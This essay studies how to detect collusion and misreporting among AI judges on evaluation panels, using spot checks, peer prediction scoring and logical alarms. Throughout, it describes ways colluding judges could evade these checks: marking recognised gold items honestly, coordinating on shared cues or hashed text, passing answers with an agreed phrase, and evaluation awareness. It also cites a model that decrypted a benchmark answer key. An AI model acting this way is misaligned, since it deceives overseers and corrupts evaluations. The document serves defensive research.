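False positives could be a bigger problem than the simulations suggest. Each measure flagged fewer than 1% of honest groups in the ICLR data, but random assignment had removed any tendency for reviewers to like work similar to their own. To find suspects in practice, Rabinovitz and colleagues propose searching among reviewers with similar expertise and institutions. These reviewers may honestly admire the same papers, so they could look suspicious when compared with random groups.

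Most panels of AI judges are also too small for this test. A panel of three has only three pairs, so the p-value can never be below 1/3, and a panel of nine has 36 pairs, which makes the minimum 0.028. A larger panel could use the test, but the organiser should first remove each judge's scores for its own family, because ordinary family preference could otherwise make the judges look like a ring.

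### Would Birch still help if Ash could not repay?

If Ash and Birch have a pact, the Birch judge should raise its scores for Ash when, and only when, the Ash judge also marks Birch. High scores in both directions are not enough to show a pact. Zitzewitz found that the marks of the leading skating countries were consistent with an eastern and a western bloc, but judges in a bloc could share a taste. Similarly, two model families could give each other's answers high scores because they write alike.

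The main problem in the skating data is that a skater never gives exactly the same performance to two panels. An AI experiment can avoid this because the Birch judge can mark the same 100 Ash answers several times, with no memory of earlier rounds. As in the earlier test for a pact, the organiser changes only what it says about the Ash judge's role, but it now adds a condition to distinguish an exchange of favours from courtesy.

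| What the Birch judge is told | Shared blind spot or taste | Courtesy to a colleague | Exchange of favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ash judge is not on the panel | Usual score for Ash | Usual score for Ash | Usual score for Ash |
| The Ash judge marks only work from outside the contest | No change | Higher score for Ash | No change |
| The Ash judge marks Birch's answers | No change | Higher score for Ash | Higher score for Ash |

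In the second condition, the Ash judge must not mark Cedar's answers, because it could repay Birch by marking down Cedar. The Ash judge must also have no role in later rounds or other contests, since deals in skating may have spanned more than one discipline.

The size of the exchange is then

R = (Ash's score in the third condition − in the second) − (Cedar's score in the third condition − in the second),

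where the Birch judge gives all four scores. Subtracting the change in Cedar's score allows for the possibility that the new instructions simply make the judge more lenient. If the Birch judge passes 64 of Ash's answers in the third condition and 60 in the second, and passes 51 of Cedar's both times, R is 4. The organiser should then swap the roles to see whether the Ash judge does the same for Birch.

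Four changed verdicts are weak evidence. If a change in either direction were equally likely, all four would favour Ash with probability 1/2⁴, or about 0.06. If there were five changed verdicts, the probability that all would favour Ash would be about 0.03. The organiser should also repeat each condition to see how often verdicts change when the condition stays the same.

An organiser with only past records can use a regression, as long as the judges' roles varied from round to round:

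y(j, c, r) = q(c, r) + a(j) + g(j, c) + ρM(j, c, r) + error.

This extends the additive model to several rounds, where q is the quality of candidate c's work in round r. The interaction, g, now covers any lasting preference or blind spot the judge has for that candidate. M is 1 if the candidate's family was also judging the judge's family in that round, and 0 otherwise, so ρ measures the extra points the judge gives when repayment is possible.

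Because q can differ in every round, a candidate doing well in one round should not be counted as a favour. The regression compares the Birch judge with judges who marked the same answers but had nothing to trade with Ash. If those judges were also part of the deal, the estimate of ρ would be too low, for the same reason that comparing judges within one skating performance understates vote trading.

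### What the judges have to know

To trade favours deliberately, the Birch judge must be able to recognise Ash's answers by a name, the style or an agreed signal. It also needs information showing that the Ash judge will mark Birch's work, and some reason to expect favours in return, such as a message or the results of earlier rounds. The Ash judge needs the same information about Birch. To keep the exchange going without relying on trust, each must eventually be able to find out whether the other returned the favours.

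Hiding who marks whom should stop an exchange of favours but not simple favouritism. An exchange may also break down over several rounds if the judges know each other's roles but never learn the results, while simple favouritism should continue. Hiding the candidates' identities would not help to distinguish the two, because it could stop both.

These tests could miss an exchange of favours that the judges learned in training. If the Birch model was rewarded whenever its own answers got high marks, and those marks rose after it marked Ash generously, it might have learned to mark Ash generously by default. The Birch judge could then keep doing so even when told that Ash cannot repay it, and R would be close to zero.

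An organiser of AI judges can also avoid the ISU's choice between secrecy and scrutiny by hiding the marks from the judges while giving auditors the full record. In a small panel, however, a judge can detect a broken promise from the totals alone. The three judges passed 59, 58 and 57 of Birch's answers, 174 in total. If the organiser publishes that total, the Birch judge can subtract its own 58 and find that the other two passed 116 between them. If Ash had promised ten extra passes, Birch could probably tell that most of them were missing. Publishing only the final ranking would make this much harder.

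## How much can a sample of known answers reveal?

Most of the tests so far compare judges with one another, so they fail if the whole panel colludes and no honest reports remain. A spot check avoids this problem by comparing a judge's report with a gold label on items that the judge cannot identify in advance. Spot checks can expose false reports and deter judges from making them.

### From 149 checks to 3,300

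Suppose that honest judges never make mistakes and that colluders falsify 2% of their verdicts. Each random check has a 98% chance of landing on a true verdict, so the chance that n checks all miss the false ones is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 149 checks:

0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049

Under this assumption one wrong verdict proves misreporting, and the false positive rate is zero.

AI judges make many honest mistakes, however. Suppose that honest judges are wrong on 30% of items, about as often as those in Kohli's panel, and that collusion raises this to 32%. A wrong verdict now proves nothing, and the organiser has to tell two similar rates apart. If e₀ is the honest error rate and e₁ the rate under collusion, the number of checks needed is

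n ≈ [(1.645√(e₀(1 − e₀)) + 0.842√(e₁(1 − e₁))) / (e₁ − e₀)]² ≈ 3,300.

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and give the test a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. Colluders falsify the same share of verdicts in both examples, but the second requires 22 times as many checks.

The 3,300 checks are enough only if the organiser already knows that the honest rate is 30%. If the organiser has to estimate that rate from honest reference judges, the test needs about 6,600 checks of the suspects and the same number of the reference judges. Having both groups mark the same items would reduce these numbers, because some items are hard for everyone.

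A raised error rate also shows only that a judge did worse than expected. To look for collusion, the organiser can use the gold labels to compare, as described earlier, the errors two suspects share on work where a favour would bring a benefit with those they share on work where it would not.

### Checking where a favour would pay

Colluders have little reason to falsify verdicts that affect nothing. If only a tenth of the items decide who wins a prize, and all the false verdicts are among them, colluders who falsify 2% of verdicts overall falsify 20% in that group. If honest judges never err, 14 checks within the group are as good as 149 across all items. If honest judges err 30% of the time, the error rates to tell apart in the group are 30% for honest judges and 50% for colluders, and about 35 checks there are as good as 3,300 across all items.

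The saving is much larger in the second case because the number of checks needed falls with the square of the gap between the two rates, so a gap ten times as wide requires roughly a hundredth of the checks. But verdicts that decide prizes may be the hardest to get right, so the organiser has to measure the honest error rate on those items separately.

An organiser who suspects the whole panel can also check its unanimous verdicts. Suppose an honest panel is unanimous on 60% of items and 20% of its unanimous verdicts are wrong. If a pact falsifies the verdicts on 2% of all items, each of which the panel would otherwise have judged correctly and unanimously, the error rate among unanimous verdicts rises from 20% to 23.3%. Detecting this change takes about 925 checks, and each gold label tests every judge at once.

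The organiser must compare unanimous verdicts with those of honest panels, because honest judges can all be wrong together, as Kohli's sometimes were. Checking only unanimous verdicts would miss collusion between two judges on a panel of three, who can win a majority vote while the third dissents, so the organiser should also spread some checks across the remaining items.

### Making a favour a bad bet

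A spot check can also work as a deterrent. Let G be what a judge gains from a false report, including any favour it expects in return. Let p be the chance of a check and F the penalty if the check exposes the report. Misreporting doesn't pay if

p × F > G.

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, the organiser has to check more than 5% of reports.

This assumes that a check exposes every false report and no honest one. If honest reports are sometimes wrong too, only the difference in exposure deters:

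p × F × (chance that a false report contradicts the gold label − chance that an honest report does) > G.

A judge that is right 70% of the time contradicts the label in 30% of its pass-or-fail verdicts when it reports honestly, and in 70% when it reports the opposite of what it believes. The difference is 0.4, so the required check rate rises from 5% to 12.5% (5% divided by 0.4).

In principle, the organiser could check very rarely and punish very harshly. But *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that payments to human workers usually cannot fall below zero, which limits the penalty to whatever the worker would have earned. With AI judges, it is hard to find anything that works as a penalty. Removal from the panel or a lower training reward will deter a model only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid such outcomes.

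### Does peer comparison reduce the checks needed?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that combining spot checks with peer prediction, which scores judges against one another, can increase the number of items that need checking. An organiser might combine them in the hope of checking fewer items, since gold labels are expensive.

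One example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but every student can see its length or formatting at a glance. Students can therefore easily agree on grades by relying on these features, even if they are unrelated to quality.

Gao and colleagues compared flat rewards with rewards based on peer comparison for items that the organiser does not check. In the following example, half the answers are right, a careful judge is correct 80% of the time, and careful judges err independently. Reading an answer takes effort equivalent to 0.06 points. A checked judge earns one point for matching the gold label. Under peer comparison, an unchecked judge earns one point for agreeing with another judge, minus the rate at which the two agree on unrelated items. The table gives average earnings when all judges behave the same way.

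| | Checked item | Unchecked item, flat payment | Unchecked item, peer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges read the answers** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| **Judges go by length** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With flat payment, a judge gains 0.30 points by reading a checked item and nothing by reading an unchecked one. If p is the share of items checked, reading is worth the effort when 0.30p > 0.06, so the organiser must check more than 20% of items, regardless of what the other judges do.

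With peer comparison, judges who go by length always agree and earn 0.50 on each unchecked item. Careful judges sometimes make different mistakes and earn only 0.18. For the panel to be better off reading,

0.80p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.06 > 0.50,

which requires the organiser to check more than 61% of items. The other option is to check so often that a single judge would start reading even while the rest went by length, but this takes a rate of 70%.

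The general theorem starts from a hypothetical case in which honest marking takes no effort and the organiser checks nothing. Suppose that, in this case, judges are better off when they all go by the low-effort feature than when they all mark honestly, and no judge gains by being the only one to stop using it. Then, however much effort honest marking really takes, the combined design needs at least as many checks as flat payment does. Gao and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, this premise held for every peer prediction method they knew of that needs no advance knowledge of how judges' reports are distributed. They also report that a system based on checks alone had worked well over three years in a large class.

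### The reply

Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem assumes its conclusion. They measure a peer prediction method by its spot check equivalence, the share of items that a plain spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate judges equally well. If judges don't mind the effort, any positive rate of checking is enough to motivate honest marking. A method that fails to motivate it even then has a spot check equivalence of zero. The theorem covers only such methods, so Xu and colleagues write that it is "no wonder" they do not help.

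They also attribute the result to three features of Gao and colleagues' model. Each judge's pay is the sum of payments for individual items, whereas a tournament that pays judges by rank can motivate them at lower cost. The payment for a checked item is fixed, although raising it would reduce the number of checks needed. All the judges who make no effort see exactly the same easily observed feature.

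For collusion, the shared feature is the most important of the three. If judges who skipped the reading in the example above had to guess independently, their average reward from peer comparison would be zero. Careful judges would still receive 0.18 for 0.06 of effort, so reading would be the better arrangement even without any checks. Xu and colleagues concede that low-effort signals may still be a very strong objection to peer prediction. Their example is that it is easier to judge whether an LLM's answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

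In their simulations, with 50 workers making a moderate effort, several peer prediction methods motivated the workers about as well as checking half or more of the items. But the simulated workers reported honestly and made independent errors. AI judges often make the same errors, and colluders can coordinate on anything they can all see, so Gao and colleagues' assumption fits this case better. An organiser who adds peer comparison to a panel of AI judges should not expect to need fewer gold labels.

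### Letting the report decide the check

Gao and colleagues suggested that the chance of a check might depend on what judges report. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, worked out the best way to do this when there are two possible grades. In their model, a student earns a reward R only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it, and reading the assignment costs the student c. The lowest check rates that make honest effort each student's best choice are

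rate after a report of "good" = (c/R) / [P(bad | another grader says bad) − P(bad)],

rate after a report of "bad" = (c/R) / [P(good | another grader says good) − P(good)],

where P(good) and P(bad) are the chances that an honest grader gives each grade.

In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, graders are right 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost. The formulas give check rates of 0.04 / (0.65 − 0.26), or about 10%, after "good" and 0.04 / (0.88 − 0.74), or about 29%, after "bad". A lazy grader would say "good" every time, since that is usually right, but at these rates doing so earns little because "good" grades are seldom checked and only checked grades can be rewarded.

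If all reports had the same rate, the teaching assistant would have to grade 50% of the assignments. Using two rates reduces this to 18% when three students grade each assignment and to 23% when ten do. These reductions require sometimes leaving the assistant's grade unused, because applying it to every student who graded the assignment would make the rate after "good" too high.

Zarkoob and colleagues also proved that making the rate depend on the other students' reports brings no further saving. Unanimity is therefore irrelevant in their model, where students are motivated one at a time and are tempted only to save effort. But an organiser looking for collusion can still use unanimity to decide where to look.

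### Can another judge replace the missing labels?

An organiser with few gold labels may be tempted to have an outside judge, such as a newer model, mark the remaining items and use its verdicts as substitutes. Those verdicts have their own biases, but the organiser can estimate and remove them using the items that do have gold labels:

suspect's accuracy ≈ share of unlabelled items on which the suspect matches the outside judge + (suspect's accuracy on the gold items − share of gold items on which it matches the outside judge).

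Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how far an outside judge's verdicts can reduce the number of gold labels needed. The limit applies to every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a random sample of gold labels and any number of the judge's verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores, even the best method needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many gold labels as it would take to reach the same precision with gold labels alone. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it is marking, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of gold labels, however many items it marks.

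In the earlier example, an outside judge as accurate as the suspect therefore could not reduce the 3,300 checks below about 1,650. The real saving would probably be much smaller. If both judges are wrong on 30% of pass-or-fail items and their errors have a correlation of 0.39 (the average in Kohli's panel), ρ² is only 0.07 and the organiser still needs more than 3,000 gold labels. With independent errors, ρ² would be 0.14. Shared errors lower ρ² because the two judges often match when both are wrong.

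In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot comparison, the savings also stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit is higher when judging a task is easier than doing it, as it may be when a program can verify the answer. If the outside judge makes half as many mistakes as the model under test, the limit rises from a factor of two to four.

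A test can be valid even with few labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true and false positive rates on a small gold set, then builds a test that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates and controls false alarms. Correcting a judge without gold labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a judge's preference for longer summaries on a dataset where people also scored longer summaries higher. The correction reduced the method's recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

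### When the judges are models

Running 3,300 checks would exhaust a human examiner, but an AI judge can mark that many items quickly and cheaply if there are enough gold labels, which are scarce. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, notes that human labels are particularly expensive in fields that need experts, such as clinical writing. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* also warns that once AI judges replace human annotators, nobody may collect the human ratings that could serve as a reference. The hardest tasks may have no trustworthy labels, because the candidates may know more than the available experts.

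Reusing old labels saves money, but a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them during the test. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model recognised a public benchmark and decrypted the answers. Anthropic flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran them with the leaks removed, eight answers were still correct, so a leak does not always change the result. A judge that knows the gold labels used in a spot check can report honestly on those items and falsify its reports on others.

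A judge doesn't need the answers to do this if it can recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. These figures measure what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted. A model could also have hidden its ability by answering dishonestly.

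Some evidence suggests that AI models can tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could partly separate evaluation prompts from real ones by reading a model's internal activity, in all six models studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution when tests reveal no failures.

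None of these studies measured whether a judge can tell gold items from ordinary grading, which may be harder because all grading looks like an evaluation. But if colluders recognise even half of the gold items and mark those honestly, the false verdicts on the checked items fall from 2% to 1%. The number of checks needed then rises from 149 to 299, or from 3,300 to about 13,100. The effective chance of a check also halves, which weakens deterrence. If colluders recognise every gold item and mark it honestly, no number of checks will expose them.

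Gold items should come from the same candidates as the rest of the work and have the same format. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to judges from every family, so a change of author alone can make an item stand out. The instructions should match too. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three older models judge the same 1,520 responses with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In the largest shift, one judge flagged 33.1% of borderline harmful answers without the sentence, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the model's release. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences. If only the real contest mentions a prize, an honest judge may be more lenient there than on the gold items, which would then give the wrong error rate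 for the contest.

The safest approach is to choose which items to check after the judges have reported, and only then ask experts to label them. A judge cannot recognise a check that the organiser has not yet chosen, and there is no answer key to leak. But the organiser has to pay for new labels each time, and some of the chosen items may be too hard for the experts. A judge may also mark honestly if it believes the whole contest is a test, and collude only when it believes the results are real.

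## Can misreporting be caught when no answers are known?

An organiser without gold labels can still use peer prediction to score judges against one another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method to reward honesty when opinions can't be checked against an objective result, but a low score can also be a sign of misreporting. The method works best against judges who are lazy or lie alone. When judges coordinate, the colluders may get the highest scores on the panel.

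### Paying for forecasts instead of agreement

The obvious scheme, paying judges for agreeing with one another, discourages them from reporting anything unusual. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good. Reviewers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A reviewer who has a bad experience can work out that the next reviewer still has a 54% chance of a good one, so she should report "good" if she is paid only for agreeing.

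Miller and colleagues instead treat her report as a forecast of what another reviewer will say. If she reports "bad", the organiser forecasts a 54% chance that the other reviewer will report "good". If she reports "good", the forecast is 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other reviewer's actual report. After a bad experience, her average score is

honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69,

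false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75.

Honesty scores better because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest average score by giving her true beliefs. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest.

But there are other equilibria. If all reviewers always say "good", each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) showed that for yes-or-no reports the organiser can adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. The paper also describes an earlier experiment on a crowdsourcing site in which people told the truth more often for a flat payment than for peer prediction payments. But the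 task took almost no effort, and nobody had explained to the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

These schemes also require the organiser to know in advance how one honest report predicts another. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by asking people to predict how others will answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. If judges expect 10% of a panel to fail an answer and 25% do, failing it earns a high score, even though most of the panel passed it. This could help a judge that notices an error most others miss. But the guarantee that a judge does best by reporting honestly when the others do requires a very large panel. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that in a version for small groups, judges earn the maximum score by all giving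 the same report.

Judges with a stake in the result are a further problem. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes that work on peer prediction for peer review has mostly studied reviewers who don't care which papers win. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all the payments until honesty is worth more than the outside benefit of lying. In their example, a reviewer loses less than 0.1 points by reporting falsely, so the organiser would have to multiply the payments by more than ten to outweigh a favour worth one point. Larger payments work only if the reviewer she is compared with is honest.

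### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh have each judge mark many items, which removes the need for both advance knowledge and predictions. A judge's score on an item is

(1 if the two judges agree, 0 if not) − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)],

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of other items that the two judges passed. The organiser uses different items for f₁ and f₂, so the term in brackets estimates how often the two would agree if their verdicts had nothing to do with the particular item. The table gives average scores under the same assumptions as the spot-check example, with half the answers right and honest judges 80% accurate.

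| What the two judges do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly, with independent errors | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "pass" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite of what it believes | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both report the opposite of what they believe | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

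If two honest judges are each right 80% of the time, independently, they agree on an item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Judges that always say "pass" agree perfectly, but the rule subtracts all of that agreement, so they score zero. A judge that lies alone loses points, but two judges that both reverse their verdicts score as well as honest ones, because the score depends only on whether their verdicts match.

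Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest marking is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that a judge making no effort can do no better than chance. They also assume that judges don't know whom the organiser will compare them with, which they say rules out collusion.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) proposed a rule called correlated agreement for scores with more than two possible values. It counts two reports as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict, so a 4 from one judge may agree with a 5 from another. The expected reward for honest reporting is still at least as high as in any other equilibrium, and strictly higher than for reporting without looking at the items. The organiser can learn from the data which reports agree, but colluders would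 then influence what counts as agreement.

### Why a shared cue beats honesty

The proofs no longer apply if judges can see a feature of each item that is unrelated to its quality, such as its length. In the spot-check example, judges who went by length always agreed when judging the same item and agreed half the time when judging different items, so they scored 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest score. The rule rewards verdicts that vary from item to item in the same way for both judges, and length is easier to agree on than the correctness of a proof. An honest judge paired with one that goes by length scores zero, because their verdicts are unrelated.

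The cue's advantage is greater when most answers are correct. If honest judges mark each answer accurately with probability a, and a share q of the answers is correct, honest marking scores 2(2a − 1)²q(1 − q). When 90% of answers are correct, honest judges with 80% accuracy score only 0.06, while judges who follow a cue that divides the answers evenly still score 0.50.

The colluders can outscore the honest judges without being a majority. Suppose three judges on a panel of nine follow the cue, and the organiser compares every judge with the other eight. If half the answers are right, each colluder's average score is 2/8 × 0.50, or about 0.13, and each honest judge's is 5/8 × 0.18, or about 0.11. An organiser who treated the lowest scores as signs of misreporting would suspect the six honest judges.

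Gao and colleagues proved that no payment rule can solve this problem in general if it uses only the judges' reports, without advance knowledge of how honest reports are distributed. For any two kinds of information that judges could report, such a rule pays at least as much for one as for the other. If that one is a cue and the other is the judges' assessment of quality, honesty cannot pay more than following the cue, and it pays strictly less when assessing quality takes effort. Combining such a rule with the spot checks described earlier doesn't necessarily help.

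AI judges can get extra points from shared mistakes without intending to. If two judges are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found, they agree on about 80% of items and score 0.30, instead of the 0.18 they would score if their errors were independent. A perfect judge paired with either of them would earn no more under this rule, because the pair would also agree on 80% of items.

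### Taking the cue out

If the organiser knows what the cue is, it can stop paying for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a rule for this while studying human workers who secretly have LLMs label data for them. The workers' cheap shared signal is the LLM's answer, so the organiser asks an LLM the same questions and groups the items by its answers. The score is then the usual one, calculated within each group and averaged over the groups:

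agreement on the same item − agreement on different items in the same group.

In the length example, the organiser would put long answers in one group and short ones in another. The colluders pass every long answer and fail every short one, so within each group they agree on different items as often as on the same item and score zero. Honest judges still score 0.18, because half the answers in each group are right.

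The organiser's copy of the signal has to be accurate. Suppose it matches the colluders' signal on only 90% of items. Within each group, 90% of the colluders' verdicts are then the same, so their verdicts on two different items match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They always agree on the same item, so their score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, the same as honest judges get.

Zhang and colleagues have two sets of assumptions, one much stronger than the other. Under the stronger set, once the organiser knows its own LLM's answer, a cheater's LLM answer gives almost no further information about the truth, and two cheaters' LLM answers are almost independent once the truth is also known. Cheating of any kind can then raise a worker's score only slightly. The weaker assumption is that, within the groups, two careful workers' answers are more closely related than two LLM answers, or than one LLM answer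 and one careful answer. This is enough for honest work to score higher than what the researchers call naive cheating, in which a worker answers some items carefully and uses an LLM or guesses on the rest.

They tested these assumptions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. The stronger assumptions generally failed. Even when the organiser used the same LLM as the cheaters, the answers the organiser got from it did not account for all the correlation between the cheaters' answers. The weaker assumption generally held, provided the organiser used the right LLM.

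To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method ranked a real worker above a cheater. On the comparisons of AI answers, the new rule did so 85% of the time, against 70% for ordinary correlated agreement. On the three labelling tasks, it led by only one or two percentage points. Its main advantage was that its results varied less between simulated crowds. In each method's worst tenth of crowds on the comparison task, correlated agreement scored 43% or lower, which is worse than guessing, and the new rule scored 77% or lower. Some of the real workers may also have been cheating, which would make every method look worse than it is.

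The rule cannot reliably catch workers who do the work and then combine their own answer with the low-effort signal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a worker who says "yes" if either she or the LLM thinks the answer is yes. They consider this unrealistic for people trying to save effort, but a judge doing a favour would behave this way. A colluding Birch judge might assess every answer and say "pass" if the answer is right or if Ash's candidate wrote it. The organiser knows who wrote each answer, so it can at least group the answers by candidate, and a Birch judge that passes everything from Ash then earns nothing on those answers. But if the judge passes wrong answers only when they contain an agreed phrase, the organiser would have to find the phrase.

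There are too many possible cues to remove them all. Gao and colleagues point out that judges can create a cue by hashing any description of an item, which means using a fixed formula to convert the text into an apparently random number. Two AI judges could then pass every answer whose number is even. Grouping answers by length or style would not affect the judges' score.

The organiser also cannot safely use another LLM's verdicts as the signal to remove when the judges are LLMs. Those verdicts contain information about quality, so grouping by them also removes agreement that honest judges deserve credit for. If the outside judge is 80% accurate and everyone's errors are independent, honest judges' scores fall from 0.18 to about 0.12. The scores fall further if the outside judge makes the same mistakes as the panel. Zhang and colleagues developed their rule for tasks on which careful people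 remain the standard, and they warn that it could reward the wrong correlations if LLMs become much better than people.

### Peer prediction with a language model as the forecaster

All these rules compare verdicts, but a judge's written reasons contain more information. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues score a review by how much it helps an LLM predict another review of the same paper. One version counts only the help a review gives beyond the paper's abstract, so a reviewer gains little by paraphrasing the abstract. Among reviews of papers from the AI conference ICLR, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. The version that accounts for the abstract penalized the AI reviews more.

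In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen apply the same idea to answers written by AI models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely it is that one participant would give a particular answer. It then reads another participant's answer to the same question and estimates again. The second participant, called the source, earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

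If reading the source's answer raises an expert's estimate of the probability of the target's answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the source earns ln 10, or about 2.3 points. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every pair of participants and every expert. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, because it only estimates how much one answer changes the probability of another.

The first theorem in the paper assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The second theorem drops this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. Both theorems assume that a deceptive participant reports a distorted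 version of its own answer, so neither covers participants that follow a shared cue instead.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen also used the scores for training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a seven-billion-parameter LLM judge to choose the better answers worked less well. The answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so the honest copies were in the majority.

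Smaller experts were often better at exposing deception by larger models. The paper's explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one relies on the source, so a misleading source damages the weak expert's predictions more and loses more points. The choice of expert matters a great deal. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

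A further experiment varied the number of deceptive models among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the three honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones. With the much weaker SmolLM 360M as the expert, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Even a participant facing three deceptive models would have scored higher on average with SmolLM by answering honestly.

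The deceptive models in this experiment were instructed to mislead but could not coordinate their answers. One model's lies still helped the expert predict another's, presumably because copies of the same model with similar instructions tell similar lies. Models that could agree on a false answer in advance should be even more predictable, so the experiment probably understates what models could achieve by colluding.

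### Alarms based on logic

An organiser can sometimes prove that a judge is inaccurate without assuming anything about how honest judges behave. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this fact to check whether a panel could meet a required level of accuracy.

Suppose two judges grade the same ten answers. The Ash judge passes eight and the Birch judge passes three. The organiser requires each judge to be at least 80% accurate, which allows two errors, but it doesn't know how many answers are right. If five or fewer are right, the Ash judge has passed at least three wrong answers. If six or more are right, the Birch judge has failed at least three right ones. So at least one judge has missed the requirement, however many answers are right.

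| Number of right answers | Fewest possible errors by the Ash judge | Fewest possible errors by the Birch judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 |

The Ash judge does even worse if fewer than three answers are right, and the Birch judge does even worse if more than eight are. So no matter which answers are right, one judge has made at least three errors and is at most 70% accurate. The alarm goes off, but it doesn't identify which judge made them. For bigger panels and more possible grades, Corrada-Emmanuel uses linear programming, a standard method for checking whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of constraints.

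Comparing verdicts item by item can reveal more than totals. If both judges pass five answers but never the same five, their totals match, yet they disagree on all ten items. They must have made ten errors between them, so at least one is no more than 50% accurate. In general, the alarm for two pass-or-fail judges goes off when

share of items on which they disagree > 2 × (1 − required accuracy).

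As long as every item has a right answer, this test can never flag a pair that meets the requirement, but it misses many pairs that don't. If the requirement is 80% accuracy, the judges have to disagree on more than 40% of items to be flagged. Two judges that are each 75% accurate with independent errors disagree on only 37.5%, so the test would normally miss them. Two that are each 70% accurate disagree on 42% if their errors are independent, but on only about 26% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. Shared mistakes, which make honest AI judges look guilty in a copying test, therefore make this test more likely to miss inaccurate ones.

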